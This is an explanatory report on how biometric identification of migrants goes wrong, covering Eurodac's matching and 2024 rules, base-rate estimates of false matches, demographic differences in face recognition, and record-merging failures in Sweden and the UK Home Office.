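# Errors in the biometric identification of migrants: how they are checked, contested and corrected

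## How states identify migrants, and the kinds of error that occur

Biometric identification means establishing who a person is from features of the body, chiefly fingerprints and faces. Immigration authorities use it on asylum seekers, visa applicants, people they find without permission to stay, and ordinary travellers. An official takes a sample, software compares it with samples on file, and someone uses the result to make a decision, such as which country will hear an asylum claim or whether a traveller may pass a border gate. The European Union's central system for asylum is Eurodac, a database that began operating in 2003 and serves 31 countries. It held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints at the end of 2025, according to *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025*, published by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database.

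Governments prefer fingerprints to papers partly because many asylum seekers arrive without documents and some carry forged ones. Names are hard to search by, because officials spell the same Arabic or Tigrinya name several ways in Latin letters. Recorded birth dates may be guesses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024), the law that now governs Eurodac, justifies the use of biometrics by their high accuracy. Some applicants also don't want officials to find their earlier file. Of the 624,517 asylum applications that eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Report 2024* counts for that year, 226,843 (36%) came from people who had already applied in the previous ten years. Many of them may have said so, but an official who had only a name would have had trouble checking.

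A record can also help the person it identifies. International law forbids states to send refugees back to persecution, a rule called non-refoulement. When a country grants someone protection, it marks their Eurodac record, and an official elsewhere who later finds them without papers can see the mark before anyone arranges a removal. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) has often criticised these databases, but its *Under watchful eyes* (2018) lists among their benefits better protection for missing children and crime victims and a defence against identity theft.

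### How the software compares people

Matching software reduces each sample to a set of measurements, which for a fingerprint are typically the points where ridges end or fork. The software then computes a score for how alike two sets of measurements are. Two scans of the same finger never give quite the same measurements, because pressure, sweat, cuts and the scanner all affect the scan, so somebody has to choose a threshold score above which the system reports a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer matches between strangers but more failures to recognise the right person. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some pairs of samples from different people score higher than some pairs from the same person.

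In a one-to-one check, the person claims an identity and the software tests that claim against a single record. A passport gate does this when it compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip. A one-to-many search requires no claimed identity, because the software compares the sample with every record in the database to find out whether the person is already there. Eurodac works this way, and its database is so large that each search has millions of chances to wrongly match a stranger with similar prints. A match threshold that works well at a passport gate could be far too lenient for a search of this size.

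Some searches return a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches from which a human reviewer picks one or rejects them all. The list can have a top entry even when the right person is not in the database. Eurodac produces candidate lists only for marks that police have lifted from objects or surfaces. According to eu-LISA, police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, ran 844 of these searches in 2025, compared with more than 1.1 million transmissions in all. A search using a full set of prints from a living person returns only "hit" (the term for a match in Eurodac law) or "no hit". The asylum official therefore normally sees one result, without other candidates that might suggest it could have been different.

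### What Eurodac records since June 2026

The 2024 regulation has applied since 12 June 2026, except for two large parts that will apply later. It turns what was mostly a store of anonymous fingerprints into a set of personal files.

| | Rules until June 2026 | 2024 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People on file | Asylum applicants; people caught crossing an external border irregularly | Also people staying without permission, people brought ashore after a sea rescue, and people in resettlement or humanitarian admission schemes |
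| Minimum age | 14 | 6 |
| Data | Fingerprints, sex, reference number, places and dates | Also a facial image, names and aliases, nationality, date and place of birth, document details and scans |
| Storage | 10 years for asylum applicants; 18 months for irregular crossings | 10 years for asylum applicants; 5 years for irregular crossing or stay |

The new Eurodac still lacks two parts. One is the registration of people with temporary protection, the EU's group status for mass arrivals. States must start registering them in June 2029, but those who fled Ukraine under the 2022 scheme will stay outside Eurodac. The other is automatic face comparison. eu-LISA announced at the launch that the new system can process both fingerprints and facial images, but for now Eurodac only stores the photograph and sends it along with a fingerprint match, so that an official can look at it. The EU regulation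 gives the agency until 12 June 2027 to study whether face recognition would be reliable enough for Eurodac, and the software is to follow within a year of that study.

The new Eurodac malfunctioned during an update on its first day, and Dutch immigration authorities said it had not been fully operational before that either, according to Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026). A few days later, eu-LISA (2026) described the launch as a "first phase". Countries were still connecting step by step, and a tool for spotting people who appear under several identities across EU databases was still in development, according to Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability*. The few countries that wanted to link their national systems directly, which account for two thirds of the traffic, began with limited functions.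 eu-LISA planned the full connection for 12 December 2026.

Lowering the age to six is the most disputed change. Its stated purpose in the regulation is to trace families and missing children. Officials must assume that a child is under six unless there is proof otherwise. Jacob (2025), in *Managing migration through data*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, calls the reliability of young children's biometrics questionable, because fingerprints and faces change as children grow and a later comparison may fail. She also points out that officials still have 72 hours to send the data, although they now have far more to collect, and that the file has no place for the result of an age assessment.

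### One applicant's fingerprints, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for asylum in Germany a year after Italian police took her fingerprints on arrival by sea. A German officer scans all ten fingers, photographs her face, and enters her names, nationality, and date and place of birth, perhaps with an interpreter's help. The officer must tell her at this point, in a language she can be expected to understand, what data Eurodac will hold and that she can ask for corrections. Germany then has 72 hours from the registration of her claim to send the data to the central system, and up to 48 hours more if it has serious technical problems. eu-LISA found that in 2024 Germany sent 25,209 sets of asylum applicants' prints late, 14% of its total.

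The central system first checks whether the prints are good enough to compare. Manual work can wear fingertips smooth, and a hurried scan can blur the prints. In 2025 Eurodac rejected 27,481 sets for poor quality, about 3%, according to eu-LISA. If the system rejects this woman's prints, Germany has to take new ones and send them under the same reference number. The recitals of the European Union regulation (its introductory statements of purpose) say that unusable prints should not count against an asylum claim if the cause is beyond the applicant's control.

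Eurodac then compares her prints with those that other countries have sent and, if Germany requests it, with Germany's own earlier records. It must return a result within 24 hours, or within one hour if a country has urgent legal reasons. If no record scores above the threshold, Germany receives a negative result and no data. In this case the Italian record matches, so Eurodac sends Germany that record, including the photograph, and automatically links the two files as belonging to one person.

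An expert may then examine the match. The European Union regulation requires this for fingerprints only "where necessary", for example when the matching record gives a different sex or the photograph plainly shows somebody else. If the expert concludes that the prints come from two people, Germany must delete the result and inform eu-LISA within three working days of receiving it.

The match helps officials decide which country must examine the woman's asylum application. If that country is Italy, Germany can send her there. The match does not establish whether she is a refugee, but it gives her interviewer a second account of her name, age and nationality. Such matches are routine. In 2025 eu-LISA counted 335,843 matches between two asylum applications, including 210,471 where the applications were made in different countries, and a further 172,120 between an asylum application and an irregular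 border crossing.

### Four ways to be wrong

A false match treats two different people as the same person. If the Italian record had belonged to a stranger, our applicant would face a transfer to a country she may never have entered, and her truthful denial would sound like a lie. According to FRA, mistakes in these systems can lead to arrest, refusal at the border or suspicion of having given a false identity. That suspicion can damage the asylum claim itself. Eurodac's automatic linking makes false matches worse because it can create a merged identity, a record that wrongly combines the data of two or more people and comes up again at the next search. Countries reported 212 false matches to eu-LISA in 2023 and 173 in 2024. These are a tiny share of all matches, but they include only the errors that someone noticed and reported.

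A missed match occurs when a search fails to find the record of a person who is in the database. Officials tend to see this as a loss for the state, because a repeat applicant goes undetected, but it can also harm the person. If the search misses the record marking a refugee as protected, the refugee may appear to have no right to stay. A missing child may not be found. In a one-to-one check, the same failure means that a traveller cannot prove that their passport is their own.

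A fingerprint match can also be correct when the personal details on file are wrong. About half of the border and visa officials whom FRA interviewed mentioned data entry mistakes, which shows that the problem is familiar to staff but not what share of records it affects. The causes were misspellings, trouble converting names into the Latin alphabet, poor interpretation, first names entered in the surname field, and uncertain birth dates. Sometimes staff had filed one person's fingerprints under another person's name. A wrong birth year can lead the authorities to treat a child as an adult, and a wrong nationality can lead them to seek removal to the wrong country. When the person later gives the correct details, the contradiction looks like deceit. Under the old rules Eurodac held no names or birth dates, so these mistakes mostly stayed in national files, but now they are passed on with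 every match.

Finally, a record may have the correct identity but an outdated legal status. The person may since have received protection, a residence permit or citizenship, or an authority may have withdrawn a security warning. When one country marks a record because it has granted protection, every other country with a linked record has to add the mark to its own. eu-LISA counted 279,536 marks in 2025, and 114,942 of them were follow-ups of this kind. If an authority forgets or delays a mark, a lawful resident can face detention or removal proceedings.

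The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind of error may not correct another. A fingerprint expert can expose a false match. But if the error is a wrong birth date, the expert will correctly report that the prints match, which may strengthen an official's trust in the rest of the file.

In Eurodac's statistics, eu-LISA uses "wrong hits" (1,246 in 2024) and "missed hits" (614) for problems caused by countries sending records late, not by mistakes in the matching software. A "wrong hit" occurs when someone applies for asylum in one country and then in a second, but the second country's record arrives first. The second country then appears to have received the original claim and has to take responsibility. Hungary accounted for 953 of the wrong hits. A "missed hit" occurs when the record of an irregular border crossing arrives only after the prints from the person's asylum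 application have been searched. The old Eurodac never ran a search on border-crossing prints when they came in, so the connection went undetected. The new one does, which should close the gap.

### Disputing a result

Whether these errors are corrected depends largely on how people treat the system's results. FRA found that authorities and experts trust biometric data so much that it is difficult to show that a match is wrong. Part of this problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Careful officials can have this bias too. If nearly every match they have seen was right, it is sensible to trust the next one, but this habit leads them to dismiss valid objections when a match is wrong.

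Contestability is a person's practical ability to find out what a decision was based on, challenge it and have it changed. People who are never told that a decision was based on a fingerprint match have little of this ability, even if they have a right of appeal. The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and whoever bears it loses on that fact if the proof fails. This matters greatly in identity disputes because an applicant can rarely prove that she was not in Italy on a given day. Courts have had to rule on how much a Eurodac match proves.

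Rectification is the legal right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. Under the European Union regulation, only the country that entered a record can change it. An applicant in Germany may ask for a correction there, but Germany has to refer an error in an Italian record to Italy. If Italy disagrees, it must explain why in writing and tell the applicant how to complain or go to court. Applicants first need to know what their records contain, and very few people find out. In 2024, when the database held 7.7 million sets of prints, eu-LISA logged 419 requests for access to personal data, 299 of them from France.

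## Estimating how often a reported match is wrong

An official who has seen hundreds of correct matches has some reason to trust the next one, but how much depends on who is being searched. The official needs to know what share of matches are wrong, and the supplier's accuracy figure doesn't give that. If a system wrongly matches 1% of people who are not in the database, the share of its matches that are wrong can be higher or lower than 1%, because the 1% is measured only among people outside the database. The share of wrong matches also depends heavily on what proportion of the people searched are in the database, which statisticians call the base rate.

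Even insiders use percentages whose meaning is unclear. A Belgian visa official told FRA that false matches were very rare but that 0.003% of 40 million fingerprints was still significant. That would be 1,200 fingerprints, but 40 million is the number of prints on file, so the figure doesn't show how many matches there were or what share of them were wrong.

### The calculation

Three numbers are enough for an estimate. Let p be the share of searched people who are in the database, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of those people whom the system finds. Let f be the false match rate per search, meaning the share of people outside the database whom the system matches to somebody anyway. Correct matches then make up p × d of all searches, and false matches make up (1 − p) × f. So:

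share of matches that are false = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

The two cases below are invented, but they show how far the result can move.

| | Asylum office (invented) | Street stops (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| In the database | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly matched | 4,750 (95%) | 9,000 (90%) |
| Not in the database | 5,000 | 90,000 |
| Falsely matched | 15 (0.3%) | 900 (1%) |
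| All matches | 4,765 | 9,900 |
| Share of matches that are false | 0.3% | 9.1% |

The false match rate on the street is a little over three times the office's, yet a street match is about 29 times as likely to be wrong. Most of the gap comes from differences in who is scanned. Even with the asylum office's better software, the street officers would get 270 wrong matches out of 9,770 (2.8%), because nine in ten of the people they scan are not in the database. With their original software and only 1% of passers-by in the database, they would get 990 false matches and 900 correct ones.

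A base rate of one half is plausible for an asylum office, because more than a third of the EU's applicants in 2024 had applied before and others had left fingerprints at a border. For street scans, such as those US immigration agents make with the phone app Mobile Fortify, the base rate depends on whom the agents stop and which database the app searches.

The formula leaves out one small source of error. The system can fail to find the record of a person who is in the database and match them to someone else's record instead. In the street case, this would add about ten false matches.

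Negative results can be wrong too. Of the 5,235 people who get a "no match" in the asylum office, 250 are actually on file. Nearly 5% of the negative results are wrong, compared with 0.3% of the matches, so an official there has more reason to doubt a negative result than a match.

The error rate among disputed matches has to be calculated separately. Suppose that all 15 wrongly matched applicants protest, and that a tenth of the correctly matched ones do too, whether from confusion, fear of a transfer or dishonesty. The office then has 490 disputes, of which 15 (3%) are justified. An official who dismisses every dispute will be right 97% of the time but will reject the claims of all 15 people who were wrongly matched. Disputed matches are worth checking even if few matches are wrong overall, because the disputes are few and the errors are concentrated among them. Having an expert compare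 490 pairs of fingerprints is a modest amount of work for finding 15 misidentified people, though experts also make mistakes.

### Database size and threshold

The false match rate per search is not a fixed property of the software. It grows with the number of records that the software compares. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of biometric software, sets out the standard model in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). If each comparison with a stranger has probability m of producing a false match, and the database holds N people, then a search avoids a false match only if all N comparisons do:

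f = 1 − (1 − m)^N

The chance that a search returns a false match is close to the number of people in the database multiplied by the false match rate per comparison, as long as that product is small. A database ten times larger therefore produces about ten times as many false matches. NIST gives the example of a casino that watches for 500 known cheats with software that makes one false match per million comparisons. One visitor in 2,000 will falsely match, so 10,000 visitors a day will set off five false alarms. If the software also correctly flags one real cheat that day, five of the six alarms are wrong.

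The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid scanned ordinary shoppers for a small number of suspected thieves, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches.

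The model doesn't fit every product. Some search software doesn't compare the sample with one record at a time, and NIST has found programs whose false match rate stays roughly flat as the database grows. A buyer can only find out whether the model fits a product by testing it on a database as large as the one it will search.

A test on a small database can understate how often searches of a larger one return the wrong person. eu-LISA's *EURODAC MSI/Optical Scan Test Study Summary Report* (2020) describes a 2019 test of whether a new type of scanner would harm matching in Eurodac. The test ran 8,000 searches with the fingerprints of 2,000 consenting people in Sweden and Norway. In 7,991 searches the system returned every record it should have, and no search returned another person's record. But the test database started with 1,890 records and never grew beyond about 6,000, while the real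 one holds about 7 million.

Software that makes one false match in 100 million comparisons would most likely have made none in the 2019 test, which involved roughly 30 million comparisons. Against 7 million records, the same software would falsely match about 7% of the people who were not on file, or tens of thousands of people a year in Eurodac. Countries report fewer than 250 false matches, so the real error rate must be far lower, but the 2019 test couldn't have established that.

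Operators can raise the threshold to offset the growth of a database, but they will then miss more matches. According to NIST, they usually choose the threshold to reach a target false match rate, or to limit how many candidates they pass to human reviewers. The similarity score is a poor guide for those reviewers. One developer's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000, and on neither scale is a score the probability that the match is right. A score of 0.98 doesn't mean a 98% chance, because the probability also depends on the base rate, which is not part of the score.

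Some police searches have no threshold and always return a fixed number of candidates, so the false match rate for people who are not in the database is 100%. Investigators can use these lists as leads, but being on one is very weak evidence of identity.

### What the best systems achieve

Face recognition has become very accurate under good conditions. In one NIST test, developers' programs search a database of 12 million police mugshots, with the threshold set so that 0.3% of people who aren't in the database are falsely matched. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's account of the results, reports that the best program missed only 0.12% of the people who were in it. The leading programs have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier with French roots that came first in most of NIST's latest search tests, reports that it has cut its errors in matching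 visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

The press tends to report the detection rate, as in Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, which led with a figure of 99.88%. This is the less useful figure for someone disputing a match, because raising detection from 95% to 99.88% in the invented asylum office would leave the share of matches that are wrong at about 0.3%. If only one person in 1,000 were in the database, even a program with 99.88% detection would produce about three false matches for every correct one.

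Governments don't always buy the best program, either. NIST has tested more than 350 programs for one-to-one checks. The one that ranked 112th on border photographs failed to match 1.08% of pairs of photographs of the same person, with the threshold set at one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. At an airport, that rate would mean about one traveller in 90 needing a second attempt or help from an officer.

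Ten fingerprints are also very strong evidence. At a rate of one false match per 1,000 searches of people not on file, the best program in NIST's large 2012 fingerprint evaluation missed about 0.1% of people when it searched with all ten fingers and about 2% when it searched with one index finger. Current software is probably better, but the number of fingers still matters because an officer with a portable scanner may take only one or two prints.

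Eurodac's figures give a rough idea of how often matches are wrong in practice. Countries reported 72 false matches in 2016, according to FRA, and 173 in 2024. If the number of matches in 2024 was close to the half million or so of 2025, about one match in 3,000 was found to be false. Some errors go unnoticed, but even if countries missed nine out of ten, about 0.3% of matches would be false, the same as in the invented asylum office. Governments have good grounds for relying on these matches in general, and an applicant who simply says "that wasn't me" will usually be wrong.

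### Image quality, ageing and twins

Some people are more prone to identification errors than others. In the Eurodac test, all nine failures came from four of the 2,000 people, with one Norwegian record accounting for three of the failures. A person whose fingertips are hard to read is likely to have the same trouble at the next office, so an average error rate is a poor estimate of their own risk.

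In a small FRA survey of consular staff and contractors, 79% said they had been unable to take or read fingerprints to the expected standard at least once in the previous year. Most of those who had problems blamed injured fingertips or skin texture. Poor prints mainly cause missed matches, because the software can find fewer ridge points to compare.

The main causes of missed face matches are poor photographs and ageing. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how a camera can put some groups at a disadvantage. Weak lighting underexposes dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall or short people at an angle. Better equipment and more careful staff can fix much of this, but ageing is harder to deal with. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, a correct match scored no higher than a false one, mostly because of ageing, injury or poor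 image quality. Software has improved since then, but a ten-year-old photograph is still weaker evidence than a recent one.

Identical twins can cause false matches. NIST (2022) tested whether face recognition programs could tell twins apart, and the programs generally failed on identical twins. Raising the match threshold helps little, because a twin's photograph can score as high as another photograph of the same person. Identical twins have different fingerprints, so if both twins' prints are available, an official can use them to check an applicant's claim that the face on file belongs to a twin.

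### Differences between groups of people

The rate of false matches between faces also varies with sex, age and region of birth, even when the photographs are good. NIST attributes the differences to developers training the software on too few faces from some groups. The software then gives different people from those groups similarity scores that are too high.

NIST used high-quality photographs, of the kind that people submit for visas, to search for people from four regions in a database of about 350,000 travellers. With the same threshold for everyone, one program produced a false match in 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not on file, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Another program kept each group's false-match rate within three times that of Eastern European women, so large gaps are avoidable.

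Part of the 80-fold difference arises because the database held more than five times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, so the women had more opportunities to match a stranger. Dividing each rate by the number of people in the group leaves a roughly 15-fold difference per comparison. NIST warns against applying its per-search figures to other databases because they depend on the make-up of the database.

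The invented asylum office can illustrate the effect of such a gap. A false match rate of 1 in 1,300 would make fewer than 0.1% of its matches wrong, while a rate of 1 in 16 would make about 6% wrong. Two applicants could be checked by the same software and told that it is highly accurate, but the one facing the higher rate would have far more reason to doubt it.

False match rates in one-to-one checks also differ between demographic groups. In one NIST example, a program set to allow about 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65 and about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35. At a passport gate, a higher false match rate mostly helps impostors, because someone using the passport of a person of similar age and origin is more likely to pass.

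Across programs, NIST finds more false matches among women, among Asian and African faces, and among the very young and the old, with exceptions. The gaps in false matches are much larger than the gaps in missed matches. Many of the people whose faces asylum offices search belong to the groups with higher rates. If a supplier's average false match rate comes mainly from other populations, it will understate how often the system wrongly matches them.

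False matches tend to look plausible. In NIST's test, people from different demographic groups were perhaps 10 to 100 times less likely to be falsely matched than people from the same group. A reviewer who checks only whether the record shows someone of the right sex and approximate origin will therefore miss most of these errors.

NIST advises operators to test the system on the people they will search, and to set the threshold for the group with the highest false match rate. The software usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph, so a threshold set this way protects the worst-affected group but causes more missed matches among everyone else. In immigration searches that trade-off is often justified, at least where a match can lead to detention or removal and a miss only means more questions. It is harder to justify where the search is meant to find a missing child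 or a refugee's proof of protection. eu-LISA will have to address this choice in its study of face recognition for Eurodac.

### Children's fingerprints after five years

FRA concluded in 2018 that a match of a child's biometrics was reliable if the child was at least six when officials took the sample and no more than five years had passed since then. Beyond five years, the research did not support a conclusion either way. FRA warned that the margin of error in Eurodac might therefore be higher for children than for adults.

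Eurodac keeps asylum applicants' data for ten years, so a girl's fingerprints taken at six can still produce a match, or fail to produce one, when she is fifteen. In June 2031, Eurodac will have held the first asylum records of children this young for five years, so there is time to do the missing research.

As a child grows, the ridge points of a finger move further apart, so a missed match is more likely than a false one. A missed match would defeat the stated purpose of tracing missing children, and it could also make a teenager's truthful account of an earlier registration look false. Operators could lower the match threshold to find more of these children, but that would increase false matches.

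FRA described equipment that enlarges a six-year-old's fingerprint so that it can be compared with one taken at twelve. Taking new prints at regular intervals would be more reliable, but FRA thought it might intrude too much on the child's privacy. At Frankfurt airport, researchers saw children struggling to reach the raised control desks, and an awkward hand position can spoil a scan at any age.

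### Iris checks on returning Afghans

In an early iris-scanning programme run by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, staff treated every match as proof. After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, the agency gave travel money and other aid to Afghans returning from Pakistan. Some people collected it, crossed back and claimed again. In late 2002 UNHCR began scanning returnees' irises at a centre near Peshawar and comparing each scan with all the earlier ones. If a scan matched, staff concluded that the person had already received the aid and refused to give more.

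Money the agency paid to repeat claimants was not available to others, and many returnees had no papers for staff to check. Iris patterns are highly distinctive, and a good iris system makes very few false matches. John Daugman, the computer scientist who invented the matching method, described the programme as using iris patterns in place of any other form of identification.

In *Experimentation in humanitarian locations* (2015), Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a scholar of humanitarian technology, argued that the programme exposed refugees to the risks of a technology still unproven at that scale. A false match would deny a returnee aid they were entitled to, and the returnee had little chance of being believed because staff took a match as a sign of fraud.

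Her concern is more serious because of the base rate, the share of people scanned who are repeat claimants. If the scans deter cheating, that share falls. False matches, however, become more likely as a database grows, and by October 2003 UNHCR had tested more than 200,000 people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 returnees are scanned and the system wrongly matches ten of them. If it also catches 1,000 repeat claimants, about 1% of its matches are wrong. If deterrence leaves only 20 repeat claimants and the system catches them all, a third of its matches are wrong, even though the software is as accurate as before.

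No one can tell from the number of refusals which of these situations UNHCR was in. A cheat who was caught and a returnee who was wrongly matched both appeared as a match followed by a refusal, and where the iris code was the only identification, staff had no second record to check it against.

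## Recording people correctly and linking the right records

European databases usually hold a name, birth date and nationality alongside the biometric, which UNHCR's staff near Peshawar did not have. Those details are only as reliable as the conversation in which an official wrote them down. In guidance for its staff, the UK's interior ministry, the Home Office (2024), describes establishing an identity as fixing a person's biographic data to their biometric information. If an official attaches the wrong biographic data, every later biometric match can be correct and still bring up the wrong details.

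### How wrong details get attached to the right person

A birth date can be recorded wrongly even when the applicant is honest and the official is careful. Many Afghans know only the year they were born, and know it in the Afghan solar calendar, where the year 1380 ran from March 2001 to March 2002. An official who converts 1380 by adding 621 gets 2001 and may enter 1 January, because the form also requires a day and a month. An applicant born in February 2002 would then be recorded as thirteen months too old, and the file would show them as an adult for the last thirteen months of their childhood.

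Other errors occur when staff take fingerprints. FRA found that Polish consulates had attached a mother's fingerprints to her child's visa application. Staff at a Belgian consulate, handling two applications with one fingerprint reader, swapped the applicants' prints. After such a swap, a one-to-one check at the border will reject both travellers, and a one-to-many search on either traveller will return the other's name.

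Correcting a record can also produce misleading search results. Staff could not change a registration number in the old Eurodac, so to correct one they had to register the person again. If nobody deleted the first registration, later searches returned two matches with different numbers and dates.

In 2016 FRA surveyed 160 border guards at six crossing points and 137 people who processed visa applications at consulates in four non-EU countries, including 62 who worked for contractors. It asked about Eurodac and two other databases, the Visa Information System (VIS) and the Schengen Information System (SIS), which holds alerts on wanted, missing and banned people. About two thirds of the guards who answered said they or a colleague had found inaccurate or outdated personal data in VIS, and about as many said the same of SIS. 47% of 63 guards said the same of Eurodac, although it held almost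 no personal details at the time.

Slightly more than half of the consular staff said that wrong matches or inaccurate data sometimes occurred in VIS, and more than 40% said the same of SIS. Only 39 to 53 people answered each of these questions. More than 60% of the border guards had failed at least once in the previous year to find a visa applicant who should have been in VIS, and over a quarter had failed more than ten times.

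None of these findings gives an error rate. The questions about inaccurate data covered colleagues as well as the respondent and set no time limit, so everyone in an office could answer yes because of the same mistake. But the staff clearly knew that records could be wrong, which makes the way officials treated some applicants in Sweden harder to defend.

### The Swedish example

Many people who applied for asylum in Sweden around 2015 had already given their fingerprints in another EU country, often while officials there were struggling with very large numbers of arrivals. Through the Eurodac match, Swedish officials found the name and birth date in the other country's national files, and in many cases these differed from what the applicant now said.

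A Swedish legal aid provider told FRA that most of its clients said they had no interpreter when another country first registered them, although they could not read Latin letters, and that nobody asked for their date of birth. When officials did ask, most of the Afghans gave their age or a birth year in their own calendar. Almost none knew what that country had written down, and the children said they had no guardian with them.

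Swedish officials typically assumed the earlier registration was correct and suspected the applicant of hiding their identity, which also damaged the asylum claim. They treated some children as adults, which made a transfer to the first country more likely. When Sweden granted protection, it could copy the wrong name or birth date into the refugee's travel document, and a wrong surname makes it hard for people to prove who their relatives are. According to the provider, clients tried to correct the data only once they no longer feared that this would put their residence permit in doubt.

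This account comes from one organisation and from clients who stood to gain from being treated as under 18, and some of them may have lied in Sweden. Officials who see two birth dates have to choose one, and a date given before the applicant had legal advice can look more spontaneous. But that is a poor reason to choose it if nobody asked the applicant for the date. For each entry, it would be useful to know whether there was an interpreter, whether the applicant saw the result, and whether somebody guessed the day and month. A match in the old Eurodac supplied none of this information, and a birth date in the new Eurodac looks equally reliable whether it came from a passport or a hurried conversation on a quay.

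### How the UK merged people's records

The Home Office stores the identities people submit in immigration applications in a database called the Person Centric Data Platform. Caseworkers use it through a separate system, Atlas. The platform is meant to give "a single view of individuals", according to the Home Office strategy in Statewatch's *UK: Home Office data strategy*, so software has to group the records that belong to one person.

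There are good reasons to link records that belong to the same person. A woman may have applied once as a student and again, years later, under a married name and with a new passport. If the two records are not linked, an employer who checks her status may find only the expired student visa. In a letter to the3million, a group that campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, the Home Office (2022) said it matches identities because of the risk of such duplicates.

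The difficulty is that the UK has no single identifier for everyone. *Matching*, guidance for the government's former Verify login service, therefore has services find a person's record by comparing details such as name, address and date of birth. Some tools turn the comparison into a score. One is Splink, which joins court, prison and probation records, as described in the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*. In the standard statistical method, each detail on which two records agree adds to the score:

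weight of an agreement = log₂(m ÷ u)

Here m is the probability that the detail agrees when both records belong to one person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they belong to two people. If birth dates agree in 95% of same-person pairs but in only one in 20,000 different-person pairs, agreement multiplies the odds that the records belong to one person by 19,000. If a shared surname multiplies those odds by another 950, the two matches together multiply them by about 18 million.

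That multiplication is valid only if the two agreements are independent, which they are not for twins. Twins share a birth date and usually a surname, birthplace and childhood address, so each further agreement raises the score but adds almost no evidence that the records belong to one person. The Home Office may use other rules, but the errors it described to the3million fit this pattern. Most involved relatives with similar details, such as twins. Caseworkers had caused others by updating an account incorrectly, and the risk rose when someone used one document number for several family members' applications.

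Even very accurate linking leaves many errors in a large population. When the Office for National Statistics linked 55 million records from the 2021 census to National Health Service records, it estimated that 99.95% of the links were right, which would mean about 27,500 were wrong. Population statistics can still be reliable with that many errors, but in an immigration database each wrong link can leave somebody without proof of their right to live in the country.

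People began to notice that the Home Office had linked records wrongly when they logged in to prove their immigration status online. *Users report Home Office system providing wrong person's immigration details* (Trendall, 2022) describes three cases that the3million sent to the Home Office in August 2022. In each, a person entered their own document details and saw somebody else's status, or a mixture of their own and somebody else's. The3million called these statuses "entangled". Some had been correct earlier, and the Home Office appeared to have needed more than one attempt to repair them. Tom Pursglove, the minister responsible, acknowledged the technical issues but said they fell below the threshold for reporting to the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

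The Home Office's letter that November shows that it had worked out in 2019 how to separate entangled records. Staff locked the account and untangled the data by hand, one case at a time. It had also built a tool to scan for entanglements and in August 2022 had run it on the records of every EU national who had applied under the post-Brexit residence scheme. It contacted people only if their visible profile was wrong and they had already complained.

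In March 2024, *The Guardian* published leaked documents about what the Home Office now called "merged identities". By then the scanning tool had flagged more than 38,000 errors, according to Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software*. Each error involved at least two people, which gives the widely quoted figure of 76,000 people. Some of them had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status on file and could not prove their right to work, rent a home or use free health care.

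Pursglove (2024) gave a different figure in *Immigration*, a parliamentary answer later that month. He objected to the word "misidentified" and described "identity islands" that combined the data of two or more people. He said the Home Office had found about 46,000 records with an identity issue, 0.02% of the total, and had resolved more than 13,000. It is unclear from his answer whether each of those records was an island, which would mean at least 92,000 people were involved, or one person's record, which would mean 46,000.

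Lord Sharpe, a Home Office minister in the upper house, repeated the numbers on 15 April, in an answer reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems* (2024). He said the fault was in the data platform, not in Atlas. A fault in the platform is worse than one in Atlas because any other service that draws on the platform can show the same mistake.

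One suspected cause was a change called Identity Document Linking. In May Pursglove said the Home Office had sent a small number of records for manual repair as part of the change but didn't know how many people had complained because of it. Garden Court Chambers' *Greg Ó Ceallaigh KC and Alex Schymyck successfully represent innocent man* (2025) reports that the Home Office kept a man out of the UK for seven months after confusing him with a deported offender, and that his lawyers thought a new database was the likely cause.

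The Home Office had by this time reported a breach to the regulator after all. The ICO opened an investigation on 31 August 2023 into the cause of the errors, the number of people affected and the harm to them. It closed the investigation with "no further action" on 16 April 2024, one day after Lord Sharpe told Parliament that about 33,000 records still needed repair. The ICO (2024) disclosed these details in response to a freedom of information request and said it had no plans to report its findings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it thought the repairs were adequate or closed the investigation for another reason.

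Merged records were still appearing in December 2024, when a Russian woman in London opened her eVisa, the online record that was replacing physical immigration documents, and found a Canadian woman's passport details, email address and telephone number in it. Bancroft reports in *Canadian citizen's personal details shared with Russian woman* that officials then turned the Russian woman away from a fingerprint appointment because she had supposedly enrolled already. The error therefore blocked the evidence that could have distinguished the two women. When she flew back from a visit to Russia, border staff told her about the Canadian's immigration history even though she tried to explain the mix-up. The two women were strangers, and in 2022 the Home Office had called merging strangers' records extremely unlikely.

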